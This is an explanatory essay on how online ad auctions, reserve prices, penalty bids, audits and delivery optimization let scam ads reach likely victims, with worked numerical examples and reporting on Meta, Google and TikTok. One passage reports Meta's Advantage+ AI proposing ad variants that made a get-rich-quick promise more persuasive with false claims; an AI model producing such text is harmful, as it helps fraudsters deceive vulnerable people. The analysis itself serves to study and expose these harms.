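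The paper proves that the charge never leads to a more annoying winner. The charge also does not lower the platform's expected profit in the main model, where bids and annoyance follow normal distributions and are independent or rise together. Advertisers as a group gain only if the charge spreads their scores out and enough of them compete. About 12 bidders are needed if the average score after the charge is one standard deviation below zero. A sample of auctions on Microsoft's ad exchange had a median of six bidders and a maximum of 15.

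If annoyance is proportional to the bid, the charge leaves the ranking unchanged and the winner pays more. This would happen in an auction among fraudsters, because what each can bid depends on what its victims lose. The charge can change the winner only if a less harmful advertiser is also bidding, or if the charge is large enough to push every fraudster's score to zero.

Stourm and Bax prefer a charge to a prohibition because advertisers tend to go right up to the limit of what is allowed, whereas a charge rewards every reduction in annoyance. This argument is persuasive for flashing banners, because an advertiser can tone them down and still sell its product. It is less persuasive for F, which can make its shop less harmful only by sending people the shoes they order.

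### When software places the bids

The charge can fail when advertisers use automated bidding. An automated bidder only has to keep its average cost within a target, so it will overpay for one impression if it has paid little for another. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) shows how such overpayment can defeat the charge.

A simple example, loosely based on their proof, has one advertiser, two impressions and no rival bids. The first impression is worth $11 to the advertiser and costs the user $10. The second is worth $0.10 and costs the user $0.90. Welfare is highest, at $1, if the advertiser buys only the first. But a program that may spend up to the total value it receives will buy both. It pays the user costs of $10.90 and receives $11.10 in value, so it meets its target. Welfare falls to $0.20 because the surplus on the first impression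 lets the program buy the second, which costs the user more than it is worth to the advertiser.

Raising the charge by 10% solves this case. The advertiser then pays $11 for the first impression, exactly what it is worth, and has nothing left to spend on the second. With many advertisers, however, no single percentage works for all of them, and Deng and colleagues construct cases in which welfare is almost zero as a fraction of the maximum. They prove that there are always adjustments that guarantee at least half of the maximum welfare if the platform can set them separately for each auction, and at least a quarter if it sets them separately for each advertiser. These guarantees assume that the platform can observe the user cost of every ad directly, which for F's ad would mean knowing that F is a fraud.

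Yan and colleagues add points for good ads instead of subtracting them for bad ones:

score = bid + quality value + boost.

The quality value is the platform's assessment of the ad, and the boost is an amount the platform adds to help the ad with the greatest total value win. The winner pays the runner-up's score minus the winner's own quality value and boost. In the paper's example, one advertiser bids 8 and has a quality value of 0. The other bids 3.5 for a slot worth 7 to it and has a quality value of 4. Without a boost, the first advertiser wins by 8 to 7.5 and pays 7.5. Giving the second a boost of 0.5 produces a tie, which the boosted ad wins under the rules. Total welfare rises from 8 to 11, while the platform's revenue falls from 7.5 to 3.5.

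Their main theorem guarantees a minimum share of the highest possible welfare, provided that no bid exceeds a fixed multiple of the advertiser's value. If bids never exceed values and the platform can give the best ad a lead equal to that ad's full value and quality, the guaranteed share is two-thirds. They also tested the method on AuctionNet, a simulated market based on Alibaba's advertising system. When the strongest rival doubled its bid, it achieved 97.6% of the maximum welfare, compared with 91.1% for the best alternatives.

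This makes it harder for a high bidder to overturn the ranking, but only if the quality values are right. In the model, an ad's quality value starts from its category, and user reports refine it later. F's ad would therefore start with the same quality value as any other shoe ad.

### Harm that does not reach the platform

The charge that eliminated F equaled its victims' losses. Stourm and Bax define the cost of an ad more narrowly, as the revenue the platform will lose because users come back less often or become less attentive. A platform that maximizes long-run revenue would use this definition, which gives a very different result.

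Suppose each victim's later caution costs the platform $10. F's ad with the false claim then costs the platform $3.75 per 1,000 impressions, and charging F for this loss lowers its score from $18 to $14.25. F still wins and pays $11.75, which consists of the $8 needed to beat A and $3.75 to cover the platform's future loss.

The charge gives the platform a reason to keep F. Without it, the platform would earn $8 from F and later lose $3.75, leaving $4.25, so it would do better to remove F and collect $6 from A. With the charge, it keeps $8. The victims still lose $18 and receive none of the extra payment. F would drop behind A only if each victim cost the platform more than about $27 in future revenue.

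Even the platform's own loss is hard to measure when the harm is fraud. Everyone who sees an annoying ad may react to it, so a platform can show such ads to only some users and compare how often each group returns. Stourm and Bax cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which the cost of annoying ads seemed to exceed the price that platforms typically charge for showing them. But F's ad produces only one victim in about 2,700 impressions, so even a large change in the victims' behaviour would barely move the average for everyone who saw the ad. Platforms also predict long-term behaviour from short-term signs of satisfaction, and a shopper who thinks they have just bought running shoes at a third of the usual price will show those signs.

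*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) argues that users can't supply the missing information either. People can't judge whether an ad deserves their attention until they have given it, and they may never be able to judge some claims, such as those for medicines. The paper proposes that the platform audit some advertisers after the auction and penalize them according to the harm they caused. If it audits one advertiser in 100, each penalty has to be 100 times the average charge it wants to impose. Advertisers who expect the penalty to exceed their profit would stay out, so the platform would not need to estimate the harm from every ad in advance. But an audit has to establish the true harm, and the platform has to be able to collect the penalty. F could avoid paying because it trades under a false name through a shop that it plans to abandon.

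## Can reserve prices and penalty prices keep fraudsters out?

A platform can make fraud less profitable without estimating the harm from each ad. It can raise the reserve price, which shuts out every ad whose score falls below it, or it can charge suspected fraudsters more. Both measures can also raise the platform's revenue, but fraudsters may still be able to afford the price that earns the most.

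### Why sellers set a minimum price

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out how a seller can earn the most when it doesn't know what each bidder would pay. If there is only one bidder, who is equally likely to value the object at any amount from $0 to $100, a seller who accepts any offer will receive almost nothing, because the bidder has no rival to beat. A seller who insists on $50 makes a sale half the time and earns $25 on average, compared with $24 at a price of $40 or $60.

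With several bidders of this kind, the seller does best with a second-price auction and a reserve that is still $50. The reserve raises the price when exactly one bidder values the object at more than $50, because that bidder then pays $50 instead of the runner-up's lower bid. But the object goes unsold if nobody will pay $50, which happens a quarter of the time with two bidders and less than 2% of the time with six.

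For other distributions, Myerson gives each bidder a priority level:

priority = v − [1 − P(v)] ÷ p(v)

Here v is the bidder's value, P(v) is the probability that such a bidder's value is below v, and p(v) is the probability density at v. If priority rises with value, a seller with no other use for the object should sell to the bidder with the highest priority, or keep it if every priority is below zero. When values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, priority is twice the value minus the maximum. It reaches zero at half the maximum, which gives the $50 reserve.

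Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, tested the theory on Yahoo's search ads. Yahoo had been charging at least 10 cents a click on every keyword. For 461,648 keywords, the researchers used the number of bidders and the size and spread of their bids to estimate what clicks were worth to advertisers, and then calculated the best reserve. The median of these reserves was 20 cents, and a tenth of them were 72 cents or more. Yahoo then set new reserves based on these estimates for a randomly chosen group of keywords and kept the rest at 10 cents. Revenue rose substantially in the first group. The gains were largest for keywords that people searched for often, that had few bidders, or that had a high calculated reserve.

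Their calculations show that a reserve raises revenue much more on a page with several slots than on a page with one. Without a reserve, a bidder can settle for a cheap lower slot that is nearly as good. With one slot and two bidders whose values are spread evenly, the best reserve raises revenue by 25%, but with six bidders it adds less than a third of 1%. With several slots, each getting 70% as many clicks as the one above, it raises revenue by 375% with two bidders and 45% with six.

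*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment at a major publisher in which reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with having none.

None of these calculations includes what happens to the people who click. Yahoo's method treated high bids as a sign of valuable clicks, so fraudsters bidding on the same keyword could have raised its recommended reserve price. The method excluded the highest bid in each auction, so a single fraudster at the top would have had little effect on the estimate, but a second fraudster's bid would have counted in full.

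### A minimum that leaves only the fraudster

A reserve price can still help the people who see ads, according to *Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (Athey and Ellison, 2011). In the paper's model, an advertiser's quality is the chance that it can meet a consumer's need. Consumers can't see quality before they click, and each click takes time and effort. A reserve removes the advertisers least likely to meet consumers' needs, which saves consumers wasted clicks and makes them more willing to try the remaining ads.

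Suppose there is one slot and one advertiser, whose quality (the chance that its ad meets a consumer's need) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Meeting the need is worth $1 to the consumer and earns the advertiser $1. Clicking costs consumers between nothing and $1, spread evenly. Without a reserve, people expect the ad to meet their need half the time, so they click if doing so costs them less than 50 cents. Athey and Ellison's formula sets the best reserve at half the average quality of the ads that pass it, here 33 cents a click. Ads that pass meet the need two-thirds of the time on average, and the average consumer's gain rises from 12.5 cents to 14.8 cents.

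A search engine that maximized only its own profit would set a higher reserve. In this example it would charge at least 58 cents a click, which lowers the average consumer's gain to 13.1 cents. Consumers would still be better off than with no reserve.

The shoe auction gives the opposite result. Seller A scores $8, seller B scores $6, and F, the fake shop, scores $18 with the false claim in its ad.

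| Reserve, per 1,000 impressions | With F in the auction | With F banned |
|---|---|---|
| None | F wins and pays $8 | A wins and pays $6 |
| $7 | F wins and pays $8 | A wins and pays $7 |
| $10 | F wins and pays $10 | Slot stays empty |
| $19 | Slot stays empty | Slot stays empty |

A reserve of $10 excludes both honest sellers and leaves only F. The platform earns $2 more than it would with no reserve, and F's victims lose as much as before. No uniform reserve can exclude F without also excluding A and B.

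A reserve price always removes the ads worth least to their advertisers, so it helps consumers only if those ads are also worth least to consumers. Athey and Ellison ensure this by assuming that every advertiser earns the same profit each time it meets a consumer's need, so an advertiser can afford a higher bid only if it satisfies more of the people who click. The assumption fails for F, which satisfies nobody but earns $48 per payment, compared with A's $20.

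Athey and Ellison leave differences in profit per sale to later work, although they mention that high-margin ringtone sellers could outbid camera shops when search engines ranked ads by bid alone. Weighting bids by clicks doesn't stop F, because its ad attracts people who want running shoes.

A reserve can still stop fraudsters who make little money per impression. Suppose the only bidder for a late-night slot is a fake shop that could make $3 per 1,000 impressions there. With a reserve of $1, the shop buys the slot for $1 and its victims lose $3. A reserve of $4 would leave the slot empty, costing the platform $1 and saving the victims $3. But a higher reserve would also leave slots empty when the only bidder was a small honest business that couldn't pay it.

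A platform could instead set a separate reserve for each advertiser. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares two ways of doing this. An "eager" auction first drops every advertiser who bid below their reserve, then picks a winner from the rest. A "lazy" auction picks the winner first, then checks whether the winning bid meets that advertiser's reserve. If F alone had a reserve of $19, the eager auction would drop F and sell the slot to A for $6. The lazy auction would pick F, reject it and leave the slot empty.

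Eager reserves provably always produce higher welfare than lazy ones, but finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Lazy reserves are easier to calculate and to test on live traffic. With either type, a platform that wanted only revenue would set F's reserve just below $18 and keep F as a customer.

### Penalty bids

Meta raises the price for suspected fraudsters in a different way, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025 from internal company documents. Before each auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans advertisers at 95% certainty and makes those who look suspicious but fall below that threshold pay more to win. Its staff called these surcharges "penalty bids" and considered them a centrepiece of the company's efforts against scams.

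Reuters does not give the formula. A simple model multiplies the suspect's auction score by a factor below one. F must then bid more to reach the same adjusted score, so when F wins, it pays A's score divided by the factor.

| Factor applied to F | F's adjusted score | Winner | Platform receives | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | $18.00 | F | $8.00 | $18 |
| 0.5 | $9.00 | F | $16.00 | $18 |
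| 0.45 | $8.10 | F | $17.78 | $18 |
| 0.4 | $7.20 | A | $7.20 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $5.40 | A | $6.00 | $0 |
| F banned | none | A | $6.00 | $0 |

At a factor of 0.5, F still wins and the platform's revenue doubles. Revenue peaks just above 0.44, where F pays almost everything it takes from its victims, and drops by more than half just below 0.44, because F loses. A platform maximizing its revenue from this auction would therefore choose the heaviest penalty F would still pay.

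At a factor of 0.4, the penalty protects shoppers, but A, an honest seller, pays $7.20 instead of the $6 it would pay if the platform banned F. A pays more because F's reduced score is still higher than B's. A pays the same price as under a ban only if the factor is one-third or less.

The penalty can also deter fraud by making new accounts unprofitable. Suppose that a new account costs F $160 and that the platform closes it after a day, by which time F has bought 25,000 impressions. Without a penalty, F keeps $10 per 1,000 impressions, or $250 in all, a profit of $90 after paying for the account. At a factor of 0.5, F keeps only $2 per 1,000 impressions, or $50, and loses $110. F would stop opening accounts, even though it could still win every auction. This effect depends on the platform closing accounts quickly, since an account that lasted four days would earn F $200, more than the account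 costs.

A penalty also does less harm than a ban to an advertiser that the platform wrongly suspects. If F were absent and the platform applied a factor of 0.8 to A, A would still win and would pay $7.50 instead of $6. If the platform banned A, A would lose all its sales from the platform.

### Whose money is the penalty?

In Myerson's theory, handicapping F can increase revenue for reasons unrelated to fraud. When bidders come from groups with different ranges of values, the auction that earns the most discriminates against the group with the higher maximum, so that strong bidders can't win cheaply just because their rivals are weak. Suppose honest sellers' scores are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and suspected fraudsters' between $0 and $20. F's priority is then 2 × 18 − 20 = 16, and A's is 2 × 8 − 10 = 6. F still wins, but it pays $13 instead of $8, because $13 is the lowest score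 that would match A's priority.

If F dropped the false claim from its ad, its score would be $12 and its priority only 4, so A would win and pay $7. A platform that knew F could afford more than honest sellers would therefore have reason to penalize F even if it didn't care about the victims. So higher revenue from each scam ad is not evidence that a penalty is heavy enough to protect users.

A penalty bid also resembles a tax on harmful ads, except that the platform keeps the proceeds. At a factor of 0.5, F pays an extra $8 per 1,000 impressions, while its victims lose $18. If the platform passed the $8 on to the victims, they would recover less than half of their losses. The platform would keep the other $8 from F, which is still $2 more than the $6 it would earn from A if it banned F. But it would no longer gain by setting the penalty just low enough for F to keep paying.

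### What Meta says the penalties did

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the aim was to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that tests in the months after the programme began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. Reuters describes the financial effect as mixed, since Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one it sold.

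These statements are compatible. Suppose A's score is $8 for a quarter of viewers and $12 for the rest, because some people are more likely than others to respond to its ad. B's score is always $6, and F's is always $18 before any penalty.

| Average per 1,000 impressions | No penalty | Factor of 0.5 | F banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of impressions F wins | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Platform receives | $11.00 | $10.75 | $6.00 |
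| Victims lose | $18.00 | $4.50 | $0 |

With the penalty, F loses three-quarters of the auctions it used to win, and the platform's revenue falls by about 2%. This matches the pattern Stone described. If his account of the tests is right, that pattern is evidence against the suspicion that penalty bids simply make scams more lucrative for Meta.

In the example, the platform gives up 25 cents by introducing the penalty and would give up another $4.75 by banning F. So Meta can lose a little revenue compared with having no penalty and may still earn more than it would with a ban. Scam reports are also an imperfect measure, because they miss victims who never report the ad.

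In December 2025, Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described how Meta treated Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on an internal list of Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide, alongside American Express and BMW. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta kept it as a customer and began charging it more.

Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but did not say when. Chinese business records show that the company shut down in early 2025. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the listed address, in a mountain town almost two hours from Beijing, did not exist.

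Penalty prices make the most sense when a platform has only weak evidence of fraud, because a ban might then ruin an honest business. In this case, Meta had already examined the ads and found that most of them broke its rules. The penalty may have reduced the number of deceptive ads Beijing Tengze ran, but Reuters doesn't say what the company was selling or how its spending changed after the price went up. Deceptive ads still ran, and Meta collected a higher price for them.

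### Auditing advertisers after the auction

Parker and colleagues propose audits that depend on how much harm an advertiser has done, whereas penalty bids depend on how likely it is to be a fraud. They begin with an example in which the bidder with the highest value wins a second-price auction, however much its ad harms other people. Because harm doesn't affect the ranking, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. F's score would still be $18 if it sold fake medicine and its customers fell seriously ill, even though their losses would far exceed what they had paid.

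The paper distinguishes two kinds of audit. Under a participant audit, every advertiser that enters the auction risks a penalty, even if it loses. The penalty affects whether an advertiser enters but not how much it bids, because the expected penalty is the same at any bid. Under a recipient audit, only winners risk a penalty, so each advertiser subtracts the expected penalty from its bid.

If the expected penalty equals the harm, a recipient audit always produces the best allocation in the model. A wins the shoe auction, as it does when the platform subtracts the full user cost from F's bid. Here F lowers its own bid by that amount, because it knows what it is selling.

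Participant audits can also improve the result by keeping out advertisers whose ads do slightly more good than harm. Suppose half of all advertisers are of a better type and half are of a worse type that bids more. With two bidders for one slot, under the paper's formula, the platform should exclude the worse type if its total contribution to welfare is less than two-thirds of the better type's. With eight bidders, the cutoff rises to 99.6%, because a better advertiser is almost always available to take the slot. Parker and colleagues compare this with Myerson's reserve, since both methods occasionally leave a slot empty in return for a better result on average, but their threshold is designed to improve welfare instead of revenue.

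Inaccurate audits can drive out beneficial advertisers before harmful ones. In the paper's example, a beneficial advertiser values the slot at 1 and a harmful one values it at 2. The platform audits a tenth of winners and penalizes 40% of the beneficial advertisers it audits and 50% of the harmful ones. The beneficial advertiser drops out once the penalty exceeds 25 and the harmful one once it exceeds 40, so any penalty large enough to remove the harmful advertiser also removes the beneficial one.

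The general rule is that the harmful advertiser drops out first only if

(chance of penalizing the harmful ÷ chance of penalizing the beneficial) > (harmful advertiser's value ÷ beneficial advertiser's value).

F's score is 2.25 times A's, so an audit would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to penalize F as to penalize A. An auditor who ordered a pair of shoes from each shop could probably do much better than that. That ratio would be harder to reach for dietary supplements or investment advice, where even an honest product may disappoint.

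### A simulation with posts from X

Parker and colleagues also simulated their auctions with 11,853 posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each post had at least one Community Note, a label on which users say whether the post is misleading. Other users then rate the note. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each post's harm or benefit, and converted the harm to dollars using published estimates of what spam and targeted ads cost users. They estimated a post's value to an advertiser by counting each like, reply, repost and click as $1.

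At roughly that level of harm, participant audits raised welfare by $20 a month for each winning ad, and recipient audits by $52. The researchers multiplied these gains by about 89,000 ads a month, the number of political ads an earlier study counted on Facebook in 2018, and estimated a total gain of $1–10 million a month. If the harm per rating were about three and a half times as large, to allow for effects on the rest of society, the estimate would be $38–55 million a month.

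The researchers call their estimate an illustration of scale, not a forecast. They note that many of the posts were probably not ads, that Community Notes mainly capture misinformation, and that the size of the harm is very uncertain. The posts were also far more popular than a typical ad, averaging 13.6 million views each, so the gain for an ordinary political ad could be much smaller.

We can learn even less about fraud from the simulation. At the lower level of harm, the average post did about $560 of damage a month, about 3% of the nearly $20,000 it was worth to its advertiser. F's victims, by contrast, lose at least as much as F can afford to bid. Perfect audits would therefore change far more auctions among fraudsters than they did among these posts.

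The theory also leaves out the cost of audits and assumes that advertisers can pay any penalty, so in principle the platform could audit almost nobody and set enormous penalties. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may be impractical and may fall hardest on advertisers with small budgets or little tolerance for risk. They also cite proposals in which speakers put up money in advance and lose it if a later review goes against them. Such a deposit would stop F from escaping the penalty by abandoning its shop, but it would have to be large. If F buys 100,000 impressions a day, it keeps $1,000 a day after paying for its ads. With a one-in-100 chance of an audit, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000 for each day of advertising. Seller A, who would keep $200 a day from the same impressions, would have to put up 500 days' profit to advertise for one day. Auditing one advertiser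 in five would cut the deposit to $5,000, or 25 days of A's profit, but the platform would have to do 20 times as many audits.

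## How does optimizing for clicks and sales steer scam ads to likely victims?

Platforms also use their predictions about each person to choose who sees an ad, which is called delivery optimization. The same process that shows running shoes to runners can show a scam to the people most likely to fall for it.

### Finding the people who respond

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) divides the process of showing an ad into two phases. In targeting, the advertiser sets a budget, chooses a goal such as clicks or purchases, and specifies who may see the ad. In delivery, the platform decides which of those people see it. Advertisers can leave the audience broad. Of the Facebook ads sampled in the study, 73% did not target people by interest, and 21% were open to every adult in the United States. An advertiser can also upload a list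 of its customers, who in a fraudster's case are past victims, and ask for a "lookalike" audience of similar people.

The platform starts with a rough prediction of who will respond to an ad. It shows the ad to some people, records the responses, and then shows it to more people who resemble those who responded.

Suppose an investment scam runs an ad asking people to leave a phone number, and one viewer in 1,000 does so. Susceptible people make up 4% of viewers, and 1% of them leave a number, compared with one in 1,600 of everyone else. The scammers phone everyone who signs up and persuade one in 100 to hand over $500, so a sign-up is worth $5 to them. An honest advertiser has a score of $8 per 1,000 impressions for every viewer, so the scam pays that amount whenever it wins.

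If the ad went to people at random, the scam would lose money, because 1,000 impressions would cost $8 and bring in one sign-up worth $5. But the scammers accept a loss on the first day. They set a daily budget of $160, which buys 20,000 impressions, and ask the platform to get as many sign-ups as possible.

| Share of impressions that go to the susceptible group | 4% (first day) | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
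| Sign-ups | 20 | 106 | 200 |
| Cost per sign-up | $8.00 | $1.51 | $0.80 |
| Scammers' profit or loss | −$60 | +$371 | +$840 |
| Victims lose | $100 | $531 | $1,000 |

On the first day, the 800 impressions shown to the susceptible group produce 8 sign-ups, and the other 19,200 produce 12. The platform therefore moves the budget towards the susceptible group, until the same $160 buys ten times as many sign-ups.

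The higher yield also lets the scammers bid more. In the susceptible group, 1,000 impressions are worth $50 to them, so they could outbid an honest advertiser with a score six times as high as this one's. For everyone else, 1,000 impressions are worth only $3.13, and the scam loses the auction. As in the shoe auction, a second fraudster could push the price up, here to as much as $50, and the platform would then earn more from the susceptible group than from anyone else.

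Ad software can find likely victims without anyone describing the group or knowing that it exists. Its members might be in debt, recently widowed or new to investing. The software only needs a pattern in its data that is more common among people who leave a phone number, and it would use the same method to help a shoe shop find runners.

### One response brings more scams

Each response also changes what the platform predicts about the person who made it. Google's *Ads on videos that you watch* lists people's previous interactions with its ads among the signals that determine which ads they see on YouTube. Meta users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the personalization system tries to match ads to their interests, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reviewed.

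The investment scam shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the platform knows nothing about a particular woman. It predicts a 0.1% chance that she will leave her number, which gives the scam a score of $5, so the honest ad wins. Then she happens to see the scam during its trial and leaves her number. By Bayes' rule,

chance that she is susceptible = (4% × 1%) ÷ 0.1% = 40%.

Her predicted response rate for the next scam of this kind is then

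40% × 1% + 60% × 0.0625% ≈ 0.44%.

That scam's score is about $22, well above the honest ad's $8, even though she probably isn't in the susceptible group. She would have to ignore about 186 such ads before the score fell below $8 again. Real systems use many more signals and may give more weight to recent behaviour, so this number is only an illustration. Still, when responses are rare, one response is much more informative than one failure to respond. If she later realizes the offer was a scam, her predicted rate stays the same unless the platform finds out.

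Outside researchers Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar loop on TikTok in *From Scroll to Sale*, using 32 automated accounts. Some accounts only scrolled, while others also liked, shared or commented on a random 10% of videos. Ads made up 25.7% of the videos shown to accounts that only scrolled, 30.8% for those that liked videos and 35.2% for those that shared them. Accounts that commented saw almost the same share of ads as those that only scrolled.

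Accounts that interacted with more ads also saw a higher proportion of ads, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between sharing and scrolling, because an account that interacts with videos at random will interact with more ads whenever it sees more of them. In the comparison, the researchers chose which accounts shared and which scrolled. They counted all ads together, so the study can't show whether responding to a scam ad brings more scam ads.

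### Who sees harmful ads on Facebook?

Ali and colleagues studied the ads that real Facebook users in the United States saw between November 2021 and September 2022. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the ads in their desktop news feed for three months, along with Facebook's information about how the advertiser had targeted each one. Of those recruited, 132 supplied enough data to analyse.

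The researchers and two trained assistants then sorted a random sample of 32,587 ads by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the website it advertised, looked at the advertiser's Facebook page and read customer reviews. They classed 542 ads, or 1.8%, as deceptive, which included likely scams and misleading claims. A broader "problematic" category also included clickbait, ads that seemed to break Facebook's rules, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. This broader category is a poor measure of fraud because about half of its ads were in the sensitive group, which includes ads for ordinary credit cards.

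Deceptive ads were concentrated on fewer people than neutral ads were. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of deceptive impressions, while 60 accounted for the same share of neutral ads. Participants born before 1980 saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait than younger ones.

Advertisers could have caused this by targeting older people, and they did include older age groups more often for deceptive ads and clickbait than for neutral ads. To isolate the platform's part, the researchers repeated the analysis using only ads open to all American adults. Their advertisers had not chosen an audience by age, so any difference must have come from how the platform delivered the ads.

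| Extra share of ads seen by participants born before 1980, in percentage points | All ads | Only ads open to all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ads of every kind | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Clickbait | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Deceptive ads | 1.1 | 1.1 (not statistically significant) |

So the platform showed older people more clickbait even though advertisers hadn't instructed it to. The evidence for deceptive ads is weaker because the estimated difference, although the same in both columns, could be due to chance in the smaller sample.

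Women also saw fewer problematic ads than men, mainly because they saw fewer financial ones. Black participants saw more clickbait overall, but the difference was not significant among ads open to everyone, which suggests that advertisers' targeting was responsible. Among these untargeted ads, the share that was deceptive was 2.8 percentage points higher for Hispanic participants than for others. This would be the clearest sign that the platform steered scams towards one group, but the panel had only 16 Hispanic members, so a few unusual feeds could have produced the difference.

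Ad delivery can also produce such differences without the platform predicting that older people are easier to fool. If honest advertisers bid more for younger viewers, scams will win more of the auctions for older ones. Ali and colleagues could not see bids or budgets, so they could not separate this effect from the platform's predictions. They also did not record which participants lost money.

Researchers can compare targeting with delivery on a larger scale for political ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) uses Meta's records of more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament election, which include the ages and genders that each party or candidate targeted and those of the people who saw the ad. But Meta's targeting dataset covers only ads about politics, elections and social issues, so researchers can't use it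 to study fake shops.

### Does turning off personalization help?

Turning off personalization led to more scam ads in a YouTube experiment, which is surprising if personal data helps scams find victims. *More and Scammier Ads* (Mai, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) used automated browsers to imitate a 34-year-old man watching videos in five countries. It compared Google's default settings with two more private ones, using 150 sequences of 400 videos for each. With personalization off, predatory ads rose from 2.5% to 8.7% of the ads shown before videos. A statistical model that adjusted for country and type of video estimated the increase at 2.69 times. Browsers with the more private settings also saw about 30% more ads in total.

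The researchers suggest that good advertisers pay less for viewers the platform knows little about, which leaves those viewers to low bidders. In the investment example, an honest ad scores $8 when the platform can match each viewer with a suitable product, and less without personal data. The scam ad scores $5 for every viewer.

| | Personalization on | Off, honest score falls to $6 | Off, honest score falls to $4 |
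|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions the scam wins | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Victims lose, per 1,000 impressions | $2 | $0 | $5 |

Turning personalization off helps only if honest advertisers can still outbid the scam without it. The YouTube results look more like the last column.

The automated viewers never clicked on an ad, so their default accounts had no history of responding to scams. The results therefore don't disprove the loop that Meta's documents describe. Someone who has already responded to several scam ads might still see fewer of them after turning personalization off.

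A platform can also match ads to the video a person is watching, which can reveal something about what they will believe even if the platform keeps no profile of them. The increase in predatory ads was largest on conspiracy videos, at 4.55 times, and was not statistically significant on children's videos or in Canada. Mai and colleagues found signs that Google's delivery system still used the video to choose ads when personalization was off, although advertisers apparently could not do so. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) found that self-improvement ads, many of which made unreasonable promises of financial success, were much more common on YouTube's conspiracy videos than on a comparison set.

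Exposure to deceptive ads also varies by location. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected ads from 450 news websites and looked for those that led to deceptive sales pages written like news articles. About 44% of these pages concerned sensitive topics such as health products. Visitors from the United States encountered 2.5 times as many distinct web domains hosting such pages as visitors from the EU. Differences in regulation or in where advertisers expect to make money could explain this gap just as well as ad delivery could.

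Platforms can limit this matching when they have to. EU law bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know are minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's compliance with three pairs of automated accounts, each with a minor and an adult who had the same interests. Over ten days, the paid ads shown to the minors had no detectable link to their interests, but promotional videos that creators had not labelled as advertising matched those interests closely. TikTok's recommendation system delivers these videos, so they fall outside the legal definition of an ad. Six accounts are a small sample, but the result suggests that promotional content may still be matched to the same people when only ad delivery is restricted.

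### Software that writes the ads

Platforms now also offer to write the ads. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes by running ads for an invented cryptocurrency business. The ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and asked viewers if they wanted to earn 10% a week. With the gains reinvested, $100 would grow to more than $14,000 in a year at that rate.

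Before the ads ran, Meta's Advantage+ feature used AI to propose ten alternative versions. Some had new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and the suggested text promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system" that did not exist. Meta recommended that Horwitz approve all ten so that its software could test them and spend more of his money on those that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements.

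Horwitz's own version ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. It brought in more than three dozen inquiries, roughly one for every 500 people who saw it. He had planned to spend about $300, so each inquiry cost at most about $8. One came from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

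This was one small campaign, run on agency accounts that Meta treats more leniently than most, so it is weak evidence of how often such ads get through. It is better evidence about the writing tool, Advantage+, which suggested ways to make an implausible promise more persuasive.

Testing the versions would have pushed the ad further in the same direction. The software counts responses to each version and moves the budget to the one that gets the most, whether or not its claims are true. An honest advertiser can limit the effect by rejecting false versions, as Horwitz did, but a fraudster can accept them all.

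That freedom helps the fraudster even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones on average. Suppose the response rates of ten versions of an ad are normally distributed around 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The best of the ten will average about 0.131%. If five of them contain false claims, an honest advertiser can use only the other five, the best of which will average about 0.123%. The fraudster gets about 6% more responses because it has more versions to choose from. If false claims are also more persuasive on average, the gap widens.

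Responses are so rare that distinguishing reliably between those two rates would take more than a million impressions of each version. A small scammer could therefore detect only large differences between ads, unless the platform also used results from other campaigns. Larger advertisers can test far more. In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of generating about 4,000 versions of an ad and testing them to find the one that works best.

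Multiple versions also help delivery optimization find more likely victims, because different people respond to different appeals. One version of the investment scam might work on people who can't pay their bills and another on people who worry about their pensions. If each of ten versions appealed to a different 4% of viewers as strongly as the original appealed to its 4%, the scam could win the auctions for 40% of viewers.

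Most of the process can now run without the advertiser's judgement. Horwitz still had to choose the countries and supply the original claim, but Meta offered software to handle the wording, pictures and division of the budget between versions. According to Mai and colleagues, Google's delivery system may even override some of the advertiser's targeting choices on YouTube.

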